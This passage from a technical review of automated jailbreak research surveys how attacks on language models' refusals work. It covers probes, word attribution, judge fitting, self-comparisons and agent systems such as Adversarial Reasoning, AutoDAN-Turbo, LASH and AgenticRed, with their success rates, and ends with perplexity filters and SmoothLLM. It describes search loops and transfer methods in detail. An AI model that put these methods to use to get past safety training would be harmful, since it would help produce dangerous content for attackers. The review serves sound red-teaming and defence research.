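Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes beat the best classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20, so they had learned more than vocabulary. On a separate set of prompts, their advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The internal signal appears to reflect both actual harm and the appearance of harm, in proportions that depend on the test.

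None of these studies tests whether a probe can rank several versions of the same harmful request by how close the target is to answering each one, which is what an attacker's search needs. The probes are trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a probe could do that perfectly and still be useless for ranking.

### Whether a measurement carries over to another model

AGILE's edits help only if a change that works on the open model also works on the target. Tsatsos examined the related question of whether a probe trained on one model still works on models developed from it. For each of four base models, the study applied the same probe to a version trained for chat and another trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

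The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the later models. If the direction rotates by θ and nothing else changes, a probe fixed to the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which would be 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%, and their AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027 across all the later models.

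These conditions were favourable because every pair of models shared a base. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used similar directions to detect models with hidden harmful behaviour. Tsatsos notes that they found the directions carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. An attacker's open model will rarely share a base with a closed commercial target.

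AGILE, however, transfers the edited text rather than the direction, so the two models only have to refuse for similar reasons, even if they arrange their activations differently. The evidence that models do this is mixed, since Zou and colleagues' GCG suffixes transferred from open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 far better than to Claude.

The target's developer can read this kind of signal directly from the model's activations, while an attacker with text-only access can get it only indirectly. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and obtained F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three sets of harmful content. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The probes had less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, though the study did not test them on any other model. In *Building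 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google describes probes as a way to detect harmful requests to a deployed model with little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation, whereas monitoring every exchange with a second model of similar size could double the total.

### The words that cause a refusal

An attacker can try to find out which words the target is reacting to, rather than scoring the whole prompt. The query-saving attack by Chen, Meng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this by fuzzing, or testing a program with many altered inputs. It estimates how much each token contributes to a refusal and concentrates its changes on the tokens that contribute most.

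A simple measure of a word's contribution is

A(i) = p(refusal | x) − p(refusal | x with word i replaced)

where x is the prompt and i is the position of the word. If replacing the word makes a refusal much less likely, A(i) is large. An attacker with text-only access can't read these probabilities. If the target refuses the prompt every time, whichever single word the attacker replaces, every measured A(i) is zero. Testing each word of a 50-word prompt only once would also take 50 queries, more than half of PAIR's limit. An open model can supply the probabilities without any queries to the target, but then the estimate is subject to the same doubts about transfer as AGILE's.

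The measure works best on models whose refusals depend on a few words, and some forms of safety training produce such models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on stock refusals with models trained only on explanations of why a request is unsafe. The first group refused harmless requests more often, and its refusals were more closely tied to particular keywords. The second group was sensitive to more of the meaningful parts of the prompt. Even training with a fixed opening phrase that didn't mention safety led to more false refusals than training on explanations alone, which suggests that repetition in the training data helps create the link between keywords and refusals.

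Innocent wording can also become linked to refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful requests from the training data and removed the openly harmful words, leaving what it calls refusal triggers. In a model's hidden states, harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay closer to these triggers than harmless requests that it answered.

Some influential words in a prompt cause a refusal only through association, so an attacker can change them and keep the request intact. Others state what the request is for, and changing them produces a different request. A(i) can be equally large for both, so a search that follows it without checking the meaning is prone to intent drift.

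Better training should also weaken the signal. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reason about whether a request is safe before refusing it. The models then refused fewer harmless requests, and replacing a sensitive word such as "kill" with a neutral one had less effect on their refusals. The word-level analysis covered only five prompts, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results for training on explanations. If refusals depend on the whole request, no short list of words will contain most of the information, so concentrating on a few tokens may save less on models trained this way.

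### Fitting the judge to real success

AMIS, another attack from 2025, searches for prompts using a judge that gives graded scores, and improves the judge by revising the template that tells it how to score. It prefers templates under which the judge gives high scores to the prompts that actually succeeded across a dataset of requests. Pooling many requests helps because a single request with no successes can't show whether a template is any good.

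This needs only text from the target, and it can correct a judge that scores polite but empty replies highly. Of the two factors of c(x), it mainly helps with u(x), the probability that an answer serves the original request. It can help less with a(x), the probability of getting an answer at all, because the judge still reads only the target's replies. If two prompts get the same stock refusal, no template can show which was closer to working.

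In an automated search, another judge decides what counts as "actual success", so fitting the template can only make the first judge agree with the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliable such judges are on the output of attacks. It ran five attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on four open models and kept the replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had scored as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. By the study's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, although its text assigns the percentages to the wrong groups.

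Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of these replies. The study reports their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. One of them, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack. The AUC was lowest for a version of GCG that feeds a judge's score back into its search. The averaged scores of several judges did not correlate clearly with the human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

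The sample makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because it contains only replies that one judge had already marked as successful jailbreaks, correctly or not. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process audio, a judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 replies. It wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies and missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones.

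For a search, though, the difficult samples are the ones that matter. An attacker learns nothing new from a judge that recognises plain refusals, and a finer score is useful only if it is accurate for replies between refusal and full compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also followed several attacks as they ran. People rated the replies about equally harmful throughout the search, and the judges' scores did not consistently rise either.

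AMIS's template might do better than these fixed judges, but it is fitted to the replies seen so far, and a successful search produces new kinds of reply. A developer who wants to know whether a model is vulnerable can reduce the problem by collecting several accepted replies to each request instead of stopping at the first, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. If each accepted reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five replies would have a 71% chance of including a harmful one, and ten would have a 92% chance. Errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

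### Asking the target to compare prompts

The most direct source of information is the target itself. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report in words how close it is to producing a given output. When they asked for a confidence score, the model gave only a few distinct values, so a small improvement to a prompt usually left the score unchanged. Its choices did track the true scores when they asked it to compare two inputs. Larger and more capable models made better comparisons, which the researchers regard as a security problem because more capable models also give attackers better information.

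Far from the boundary, a verdict carries only a small fraction of a bit, but a comparison between two refused prompts can carry up to a full bit if the attacker has no idea which is better. HopSkipJump, the attack on image classifiers, sees only the sign of S(x), which is the same for every input on one side of the boundary. A reliable comparison between x and x′ would give the sign of S(x′) − S(x), which can vary even among inputs on the same side. However, the comparison gives only the model's stated preference, so its usefulness depends on how closely that preference tracks c(x).

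Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, found a similar difference in a harmless setting. They asked five models 14 sets of multiple-choice questions and wanted to know how well each model could identify its own mistakes. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, for half of all questions. Shrivastava and colleagues instead showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which it was more confident about. They repeated this with many pairs and converted the choices into scores. In one of their methods, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that question i wins against question j is

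P(i wins) = s(i)/(s(i) + s(j))

where s(i) and s(j) are the scores, chosen to fit all the comparisons as well as possible. Fitting them together matters because a model's choices can be inconsistent. It may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The measure of success was the model's accuracy averaged over increasing shares of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about.

| Model | Gain over stating a confidence | Gain over combining 15 stated confidences |
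|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 points | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 points | −0.1 points |

Comparisons gave moderately better results than a single stated confidence for every model, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when it stated its confidence 15 times than with comparisons. More comparisons improved the ranking up to a point. For GPT-4o, the advantage of comparisons over repeated stated confidences doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 points between five and ten comparisons per question, then stopped growing. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing made its results slightly worse.

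In a setting closer to an attacker's, GPT-4o compared the difficulty of two questions without seeing its answers. Its score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below its score when it stated a confidence with the answer available. A model can apparently judge something about how it will respond before responding.

These tests concern whether an answer is correct, and predicting refusal may be easier or harder. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies comparing confidence stated in words with confidence read from token probabilities have reached different conclusions, and that the choice of measurement can change which looks better even when the answers are the same. The advantage of comparisons in one setting therefore may not hold in another. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' check against true scores is more relevant evidence because it concerns the quantities their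 attacks try to change.

The method also has practical weaknesses. Every comparison uses a query and leaves a record with the provider. A safety-trained target can refuse to compare two harmful prompts, and a developer could train it to refuse or watch for accounts that ask for many comparisons.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues' jailbreaks change random tokens in a suffix. The search uses comparisons to choose the better of two suffixes, but this doesn't make either one readable, because readability depends on how an attack produces its candidates. In principle, an attacker model could write whole sentences and use the same comparisons to choose between them, but results for random suffixes can't show how well this would work. Unlike suffixes, which leave the request itself unchanged, rewrites of the request may differ in meaning, and the target might prefer the one with the more limited request.

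### The signals side by side

| Signal | Access needed | Readability of the prompts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards harmless prompts (xJailbreak) | Text from the target, embeddings from another model | Readable rewrites | Phrasing or a milder request can raise the reward while c(x) stays low |
| Activations that guide edits (AGILE) | Text from the target, internal access to an open model | Readable if the edits keep the sentences natural | The target may refuse for different reasons from the open model |
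| Words that cause the refusal (fuzzing) | Text from the target, plus an open model or many extra queries | Depends on the replacements | The most influential words may be the ones that state the request |
| Fitted judge (AMIS) | Text from the target, plus a dataset of scored attempts | Readable, because a language model writes the prompts | Identical refusals get identical scores, and the search can exploit the judge's errors |
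| The target's own comparisons (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | Text from the target, with extra queries for the comparisons | Unreadable suffixes in the jailbreaks tested | The target may decline to compare, or its stated preference may not match its behaviour |

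## Agents that revise whole sentences

The jailbreak searches guided by the target's own comparisons changed random suffixes. An attacker who wants readable prompts needs a way to turn a finer signal into a rewrite. PAIR uses one model to read a refusal, decide what went wrong and write the next prompt. Agent systems divide this work among several model calls with different instructions, and many keep a record across attempts.

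They can add four things to PAIR's loop:

- Separate roles. One call writes prompts, another studies the results and a third revises the plan. All three may use the same underlying model.
- Explicit diagnosis. A model puts into words why some prompts did better than others, and the system passes this explanation on to the next round.
- Memory across requests. PAIR starts each harmful request from nothing, whereas some agent systems reuse what worked on earlier ones.
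- Search with backtracking. The system stores several candidates and returns to an older one if its latest revisions do worse.

### Adversarial Reasoning

Sabbaghi and colleagues blame sparse feedback for the failures of earlier searches, so they designed Adversarial Reasoning to use a more gradual signal. The method edits a "reasoning string" S, a set of written instructions from which the attacker model generates prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. Each change to S therefore affects every prompt the attacker then generates from it.

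The signal is a loss of the kind GCG uses:

L(P) = −log p(y | P) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | P, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here P is a prompt, y is a compliant opening chosen for the request, and yᵢ is its i-th token. GCG needs the gradient of this loss, but Adversarial Reasoning needs only its value. If a rewrite raises the opening's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the loss falls from 9.2 to 4.6 (in natural logarithms), even though the target will almost certainly refuse both prompts.

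The search runs for 15 rounds, each with five steps:

1. Select. The program takes the highest-scoring string from a buffer that holds up to 32.
2. Write. The attacker model writes 16 prompts from that string, and the program sorts them by loss.
3. Diagnose. A feedback model reads eight of the sorted prompts and explains what the better ones have in common. The program repeats this to get eight explanations.
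4. Revise. A refiner model makes a small change to the string in response to each explanation, which gives eight new strings.
5. Store. The program scores each new string by V(S) = −min L(Pᵢ), where the minimum is over 16 prompts written from it. The new strings join the buffer, and the lowest-scoring ones drop out if it is full.

The score uses the minimum because an attacker needs only one prompt to work. Backtracking happens in step 1. If none of the eight new strings beats an older one in the buffer, the next round continues from the older one.

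The feedback model receives the prompts sorted by loss, but not the losses themselves. In early trials, weaker models that received the losses in random order had trouble sorting the prompts, probably because long stretches of text separated the numbers. When the prompts are already sorted, the model only has to explain the order.

A full run collects 240 replies from the target. It also computes the loss about 1,900 more times to score new strings, which requires running the target but not generating a reply.

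### Results on open models

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the method on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and checked the apparent successes by hand. The three sentence-level methods in the table use Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. The last three targets had extra training to resist attacks.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
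| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 2% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 6% | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The lead over TAP is only six requests on each of the three Llama models, but it is consistent. A token-level method that combines a hand-written template with random search did better on the ordinary Llama 3, at 100%, but failed completely on both hardened models. Training against meaningless strings evidently protects much less against readable prompts.

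The loss predicts success imperfectly. It fell until about the tenth round and then levelled off. On the hardened Llama 3 it stayed high even for prompts that worked, because the target's replies did not begin with the expected opening, and sometimes the target refused first and then complied. Successful runs had lower losses on average than failed ones, but this was already true in the first round, so part of the difference is probably due to easier requests.

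### Whether the feedback helps

If the explanations guide the search, giving the feedback model the prompts in the wrong order should mislead it. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried this on ten requests against the hardened Llama 3. The search had succeeded on all ten with the correct order, but it succeeded on five with the order reversed and four with a random order.

This suggests that the explanations matter, but it overstates how much, because the researchers chose these ten requests for the search's earlier success on them. The attacker samples its prompts at random, so a second run in the correct order might also have missed a few, but the researchers don't report one. Even with misleading feedback, the search succeeded on about half the requests, so repeated sampling accounts for some of its success.

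In a second test, the revised instructions made the attacker relatively less likely to repeat its high-loss prompts over 100 rounds of feedback. The effect was weaker for the two worst prompts in each batch, perhaps because the feedback model gives too much weight to the end of its input.

Adversarial Reasoning differs most clearly from PAIR in the later rounds. When Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from 3 rounds to 15 against Llama 2, it gained only two more jailbreaks, 11% of its total. Adversarial Reasoning found 37% of its Llama 2 jailbreaks after the third round, and 57% of those against the hardened Llama 3. If the Llama 2 figures come from the same runs as the table, Adversarial Reasoning was only about four requests ahead of PAIR after 3 rounds and 13 ahead after 15. After several refusals, PAIR tended to drift away from the original request.

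### Targets that return only text

The loss requires token probabilities, which a text-only target doesn't return. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore ran the search on surrogate models and sent the resulting prompts to the real target. They first sent only the best prompt, then every prompt the attacker had written. They also averaged the loss over three surrogates (Llama 2, the hardened Llama 3 and R2D2) to favour prompts that suit all of them.

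| Target | PAIR | TAP | One prompt, best surrogate | All prompts, best surrogate | All prompts, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 14% | 30% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 4% | 18% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 18% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 42% | 94% | 86% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Averaging three surrogates helped most on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o and Gemini, the best single surrogate did slightly better, but an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Cygnet, a version of the hardened Llama 3 with a strict filter, blocked almost everything. The 56% on o1-preview shows that transfer can work, but all these targets are from 2024 or earlier, so results on current models may differ.

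These targets' responses don't affect the search. The attack on them is best-of-N sampling, with up to 240 prompts from an attacker that used feedback from surrogate models. Single prompts have low success rates, so the attack depends heavily on sending many. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report a comparison with 240 prompts written from the initial string without any feedback, which would be needed to measure how much the surrogates' loss contributes. They also repeated a query up to three times when the filter on o1-preview or Gemini blocked it, because those filters behaved randomly.

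### Memory across requests

Adversarial Reasoning discards what it has learned when it moves to a new request, but *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps it. An attacker model writes prompts and a scorer model rates the replies. Whenever one prompt scores higher than another, a summariser model names and defines the difference as a "strategy" and adds it to a library.

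The library stores each strategy with an embedding of the target's reply that came before the improvement. When the target later gives a similar reply, the system looks up the strategies that helped before and passes the ones with the largest gains to the attacker. This uses the wording of a refusal, which a numerical score does not capture, but the lookup could not tell situations apart if the target always gave the same stock refusal. If the library contains only strategies that barely helped, the system tells the attacker to avoid them and try something else.

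AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged 56.4% with Gemma 7B as the attacker and 57.7% with Llama 3 70B across 400 HarmBench requests and eight targets. TAP averaged 26.0% and PAIR 22.8%. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 83.8% with Gemma and 88.5% with Llama. In a wider comparison, it was only 3.0% against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1.

AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful jailbreak, while PAIR and TAP needed about 52. These figures exclude the attempts AutoDAN-Turbo used to build its strategy library. Before the test, it made five passes over the same 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass, or 750 in total. Liu and colleagues gave the rival methods the same total number of attempts when comparing success rates, so the exclusion mainly affects the query counts. The strategies also worked on a set of new requests, where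 success fell by less than 4%.

Liu and colleagues also built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B as both attacker and target, then gave it to other attackers. This helps to separate the effect of memory from that of the attacker. The last column shows the results after the new attacker had added its own strategies.

| Target | Llama 2 7B attacks, original library | Llama 3 70B attacks, original library | Llama 3 70B attacks, updated library |
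|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 64.4% | 65.9% |

The stronger attacker added between 6 and 18 percentage points with the library held fixed. Updating the library then added less than two points overall, and at most about five for any pair of models tested. The library's first 21 strategies may still have helped a lot, but the main experiments don't include a run with the same attacker and an empty library, which would show how much.

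Other researchers have not consistently reproduced AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over simpler methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, tested it on seven newer models, where its average success rate was 49.7%, compared with 58.2% for TAP and 65.0% for PAIR. It never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests. In tests by Nafi and colleagues, it averaged 34.8%, between PAIR's 27.5% and TAP's 40.7%. Sabbaghi and colleagues could not reproduce its results from the official code because the attacker model did not produce output in the expected format. A system with more parts has more ways to fail when someone else sets it up, so these results may reflect the implementation as much as the value of memory.

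In *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe EMJO, a more recent system that stores both kinds of experience. An attacker, an analyser and a judge work in a loop and share an "experience bank" of successful prompts and reusable patterns. Across two sets of requests and a range of target models, the largest reported gains over earlier black-box attacks were an 11-percentage-point higher success rate and 7.9 times fewer queries. The comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the bank and how much from the analyser.

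### Combining existing attacks

Nafi and colleagues built LASH on the observation that no single attack is best everywhere. In their tests, TAP did best among its three component attacks on four of six targets, PAIR on one and AutoDAN-Turbo on one. LASH runs all three briefly, with at most 20 queries in total, and keeps the prompts they produce as seeds. It then gives each seed a weight

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

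and asks a language model to write one coherent prompt that draws on each seed in proportion to its weight. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and makes random changes to them, searches over the numbers zᵢ. The search therefore takes place in a space of a few continuous numbers, where a small step is possible, even though the prompt that comes out may change abruptly.

The table gives success rates on 100 requests, with up to 160 queries each. GPT-4o mini judged whether a reply met the original request.

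| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | LASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 31% | 7% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 68% | 50% | 89% |
| Vicuna 7B | 49% | 17% | 38% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 51% | 40% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 53% | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

LASH averaged 30 queries per request, including those for the seeds. GPT-4o mini wrote the combined prompts, scored them during the search and judged the final results, so a prompt that exploited its mistakes as a judge would still count as a success. Using an open model to write the prompts instead lowered the average success rate only slightly, from 73.6% to 72.0%.

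Nafi and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by giving every seed equal influence. On GPT-4o mini, success fell from 85% to 24%, well below what any of the three component attacks achieved alone. Success fell less on the other targets. Mixing alone therefore does not always help, and the gain seems to come from trying different mixtures and keeping one that works. But searching over weights also tests more prompts, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

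They also compared LASH with an ideal selector that succeeds whenever any seed does. LASH did better on all six targets, by 80% to 49% on Llama 2 and 83% to 65% on Vicuna. Part of this gap again comes from budget, since the seeds had at most 20 queries and LASH had up to 160. The selector's 49% on Llama 2 is also puzzling, because the three component attacks succeeded on 1%, 31% and 7% of requests with up to 160 queries each, so together they could have covered at most 39%. Either the component attacks vary a lot between runs or their settings in the main comparison did not suit them.

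### Searching over attack designs

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model design the whole attack system. GPT-5, acting as a "meta agent", reads an archive of earlier designs and their success rates, then writes the code for several new ones. The researchers test these on a small set of requests, then run the best one on a larger set and add it to the archive. Lists of failed and successful prompts pass from one generation to the next.

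The archive began with two designs. One was a simple loop of criticism and revision. The other was a version of Adversarial Reasoning that uses the judge's confidence instead of the target's token probabilities, so it needs only text from the target.

The best design reached a success rate of 96% on Llama 2 7B within six generations, 98% on Llama 3 8B within four and 100% on Qwen3 8B within two. Adversarial Reasoning scored 60%, 88% and 80% on the same models. Without further adjustment, designs evolved on the small models succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2, 60% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5 (the paper's text gives 44%). Yuan and colleagues took the rival methods' figures on these commercial models from another paper, so the comparison is rough.

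Some of the attacks counted as successes are weak. The HarmBench judge accepted 96% of the attacks from the design for Llama 2, but the design averaged only 0.58 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, which also rates how specific and convincing a reply is. Five people labelled 200 replies to check the HarmBench judge. The published error rates imply that it accepted 13 of the 52 replies that people counted as failures. It agreed with people on 88.5% of the sample, so it is a reasonable judge, but evolution also selects for attacks that it wrongly accepts.

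Yuan and colleagues changed three parts of AgenticRed in turn. With a weaker attacker model, the evolved design still beat the baselines. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 as the meta agent, the search did not find as good a design. When they removed the Adversarial Reasoning variant from the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. AgenticRed therefore depends on a capable meta agent and a good human design to start from.

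The designs also became repetitive. Over ten generations against Llama 2, every design used fixed attack templates and a genetic algorithm, and eight used instructions that discourage refusals. All three techniques appear in published research that was probably in the meta agent's training data.

### Whether the prompts are clearer and better aimed

Papers on agent systems often describe their prompts as more natural or more precise than earlier ones. This is clearly true compared with GCG's suffixes, but there is little evidence that it is true compared with PAIR's and TAP's prompts. The main experiments on Adversarial Reasoning, AutoDAN-Turbo, LASH and AgenticRed measure successes and queries, but don't include human ratings of how clear the prompts are. In Nafi and colleagues' tests, a filter against improbable text had almost no effect on PAIR or TAP, so passing such a filter doesn't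 distinguish agents from these earlier methods.

Some agent systems produce less natural prompts. AgenticRed's best design joins the first half of one prompt to the second half of another and adds further instructions at random. In EvoSynth, built by Chen and colleagues, agents write and revise programs that generate the prompts. One type of program assembles a story from randomly chosen parts and hides the request under several layers of encoding. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as long, highly structured and hard to analyse. A prompt's readability comes from the attacker's instructions and habits, and a search that rewards only success can reduce it because readability earns no reward.

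To aim well, a search needs a signal that shows which side of the target's decision boundary a prompt is on and how far away it is. Adversarial Reasoning has such a signal when it can read the target's token probabilities, and a test with reversed feedback suggests that it uses the signal. When the target returns only text, Adversarial Reasoning aims at the boundaries of surrogate models instead. LASH gives every refusal a score of zero, so its scores don't show how close a refused prompt was to the boundary. AutoDAN-Turbo's scorer also reads only the target's reply.

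Nafi and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to predict which prompts would succeed, and LASH's prompts generally scored higher than those of other attacks. When they copied hidden states from a successful LASH run into a failed run of one of its seeds, the failed run's internal state became more like that of a successful run, most strongly when they copied from the middle layers. This shows that the combined prompts change how the model processes the request, but not that the search had information about where the boundary was, since prompts found by blind sampling and kept because they worked would probably get similar probe scores.

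A direct test would estimate c(x), the probability of a harmful reply, for each successive prompt in a search and check whether c(x) rises. The main tests of all four systems set the target's temperature at or near zero, where each prompt either works or fails.

### Separating the sources of improvement

A stronger attacker model can improve results without any change in design. Panfilov and colleagues used their 600 pairs of attacker and target to estimate by how much. They define the capability gap as

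δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

where logit means the log-odds, and a and t are the attacker's and target's scores on MMLU-Pro. For each target, they then fit a line to the highest success rate that each attacker achieved with any of four attack methods:

logit(success rate) = kδ + b

The median line across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker as capable as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 62%, about as well as the strongest one tested, would succeed on about 7% of requests to a target that scores 82%. Raising the attacker's score to 82% would add 24 percentage points to its success rate, twice Adversarial Reasoning's lead over TAP on Llama 3.

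Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on social-science questions than on science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and understanding people matter more than technical knowledge in these attacks, though they note that the correlation doesn't prove this. They also found that Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a request over several turns, did worse than PAIR and TAP with the same number of queries. They attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker.

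Sabbaghi and colleagues varied both the attacker and the method, with Llama 3 8B as the target.

| Attacker | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 20% | 18% | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66% | 76% | 88% |

Using the stronger attacker raised the success rate by 46 percentage points for PAIR, 58 for TAP and 24 for Adversarial Reasoning. The agent system made a weak attacker almost as successful as a strong one using PAIR, so design matters, especially when the attacker is weak. But the system also had a finer score than its rivals and used many more queries than PAIR's usual limit of 90.

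The score may contribute less to an attack's success than one would expect. Yuan and colleagues' text-only version of Adversarial Reasoning, guided by the judge's confidence, succeeded on about 50% of requests against Llama 2, compared with 60% for the original. This comparison comes closest to measuring what an attacker loses without token probabilities, although the two versions differ in other details. For PAIR, a more accurate score seems to make no difference to the prompts the attacker writes. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge that gave it feedback, the share of requests for which at least one of 25 prompts worked hardly changed. A better judge only made the top-ranked prompt more likely to work. PAIR's attacker may use scores poorly, while a feedback model that compares many ranked prompts at once can use them better.

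EvoSynth provides the most direct evidence on what each agent contributes, because Chen and colleagues replaced its agents one at a time with simpler alternatives. The full system, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 95.9% of requests on average. Success fell to 68.1% when they replaced the agent that writes and revises the attack programs, and to 84.6% when they replaced the coordinator, which analyses each failure and decides which agent should try again. Replacing the agent that carries on the conversation lowered success by 6.3 points, and replacing the one that chooses the initial approach lowered it by 4.8. Diagnosing failures therefore seems useful, but less so than being able to produce a new kind of attack. These figures may not apply to single-turn systems that rewrite sentences.

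None of these studies compares one model performing every role in a single call with the same model split into separate roles, using the same score and number of queries. Adversarial Reasoning could support that experiment fairly easily by removing the feedback and refiner models and giving the ranked prompts directly to the attacker.

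## Readable prompts and the defences they meet

Both PAIR's simple loop and the more elaborate agent systems mostly produce prompts that a person could have written. This helps an attacker get past defences that detect strange text, but helps much less against defences that assess the request or the information revealed in the reply.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text x of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

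PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

A prompt has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/20. Fluent sentences score low because each word makes the next fairly predictable. GCG's suffixes score high because such sequences almost never appear in ordinary text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A filter can therefore block many token-level attacks by refusing every prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

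Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. If 30 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 240, well below a threshold of 1,000. Some filters avoid this by scoring a short window of tokens at a time.

Chao and colleagues tested two defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, against PAIR and GCG. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in their test set. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt (ten in this test), randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. The GCG suffixes used against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from attacks on Vicuna.

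| Target | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| Vicuna 13B | GCG | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 0% | 1% |

The filter stopped nearly all the GCG suffixes but few of PAIR's prompts, except on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate fell by two thirds. The filter checks only the prompt, which the target can't affect once it is written, so either PAIR's prompts for GPT-3.5 were more unusual than its others, or some of them failed when the researchers sent them a second time.

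SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success much more than the perplexity filter did, so readable prompts can also be fragile. This may be because PAIR stops at the first prompt that works. Such a prompt may be so close to the decision boundary that changing a few characters brings back the refusal. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against undefended models and then sent the finished prompts to defended ones. An attacker who ran the whole search against the defended model might do better.

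### An audit of input-side defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against what they call semantic jailbreaks, which are fluent prompts that cannot be made harmless by deleting a short passage. They collected 100 prompts, most of them from more than 40 public sources, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. This produced 13,800 records.

Without any defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56, so these two models account for most of the differences in the table.

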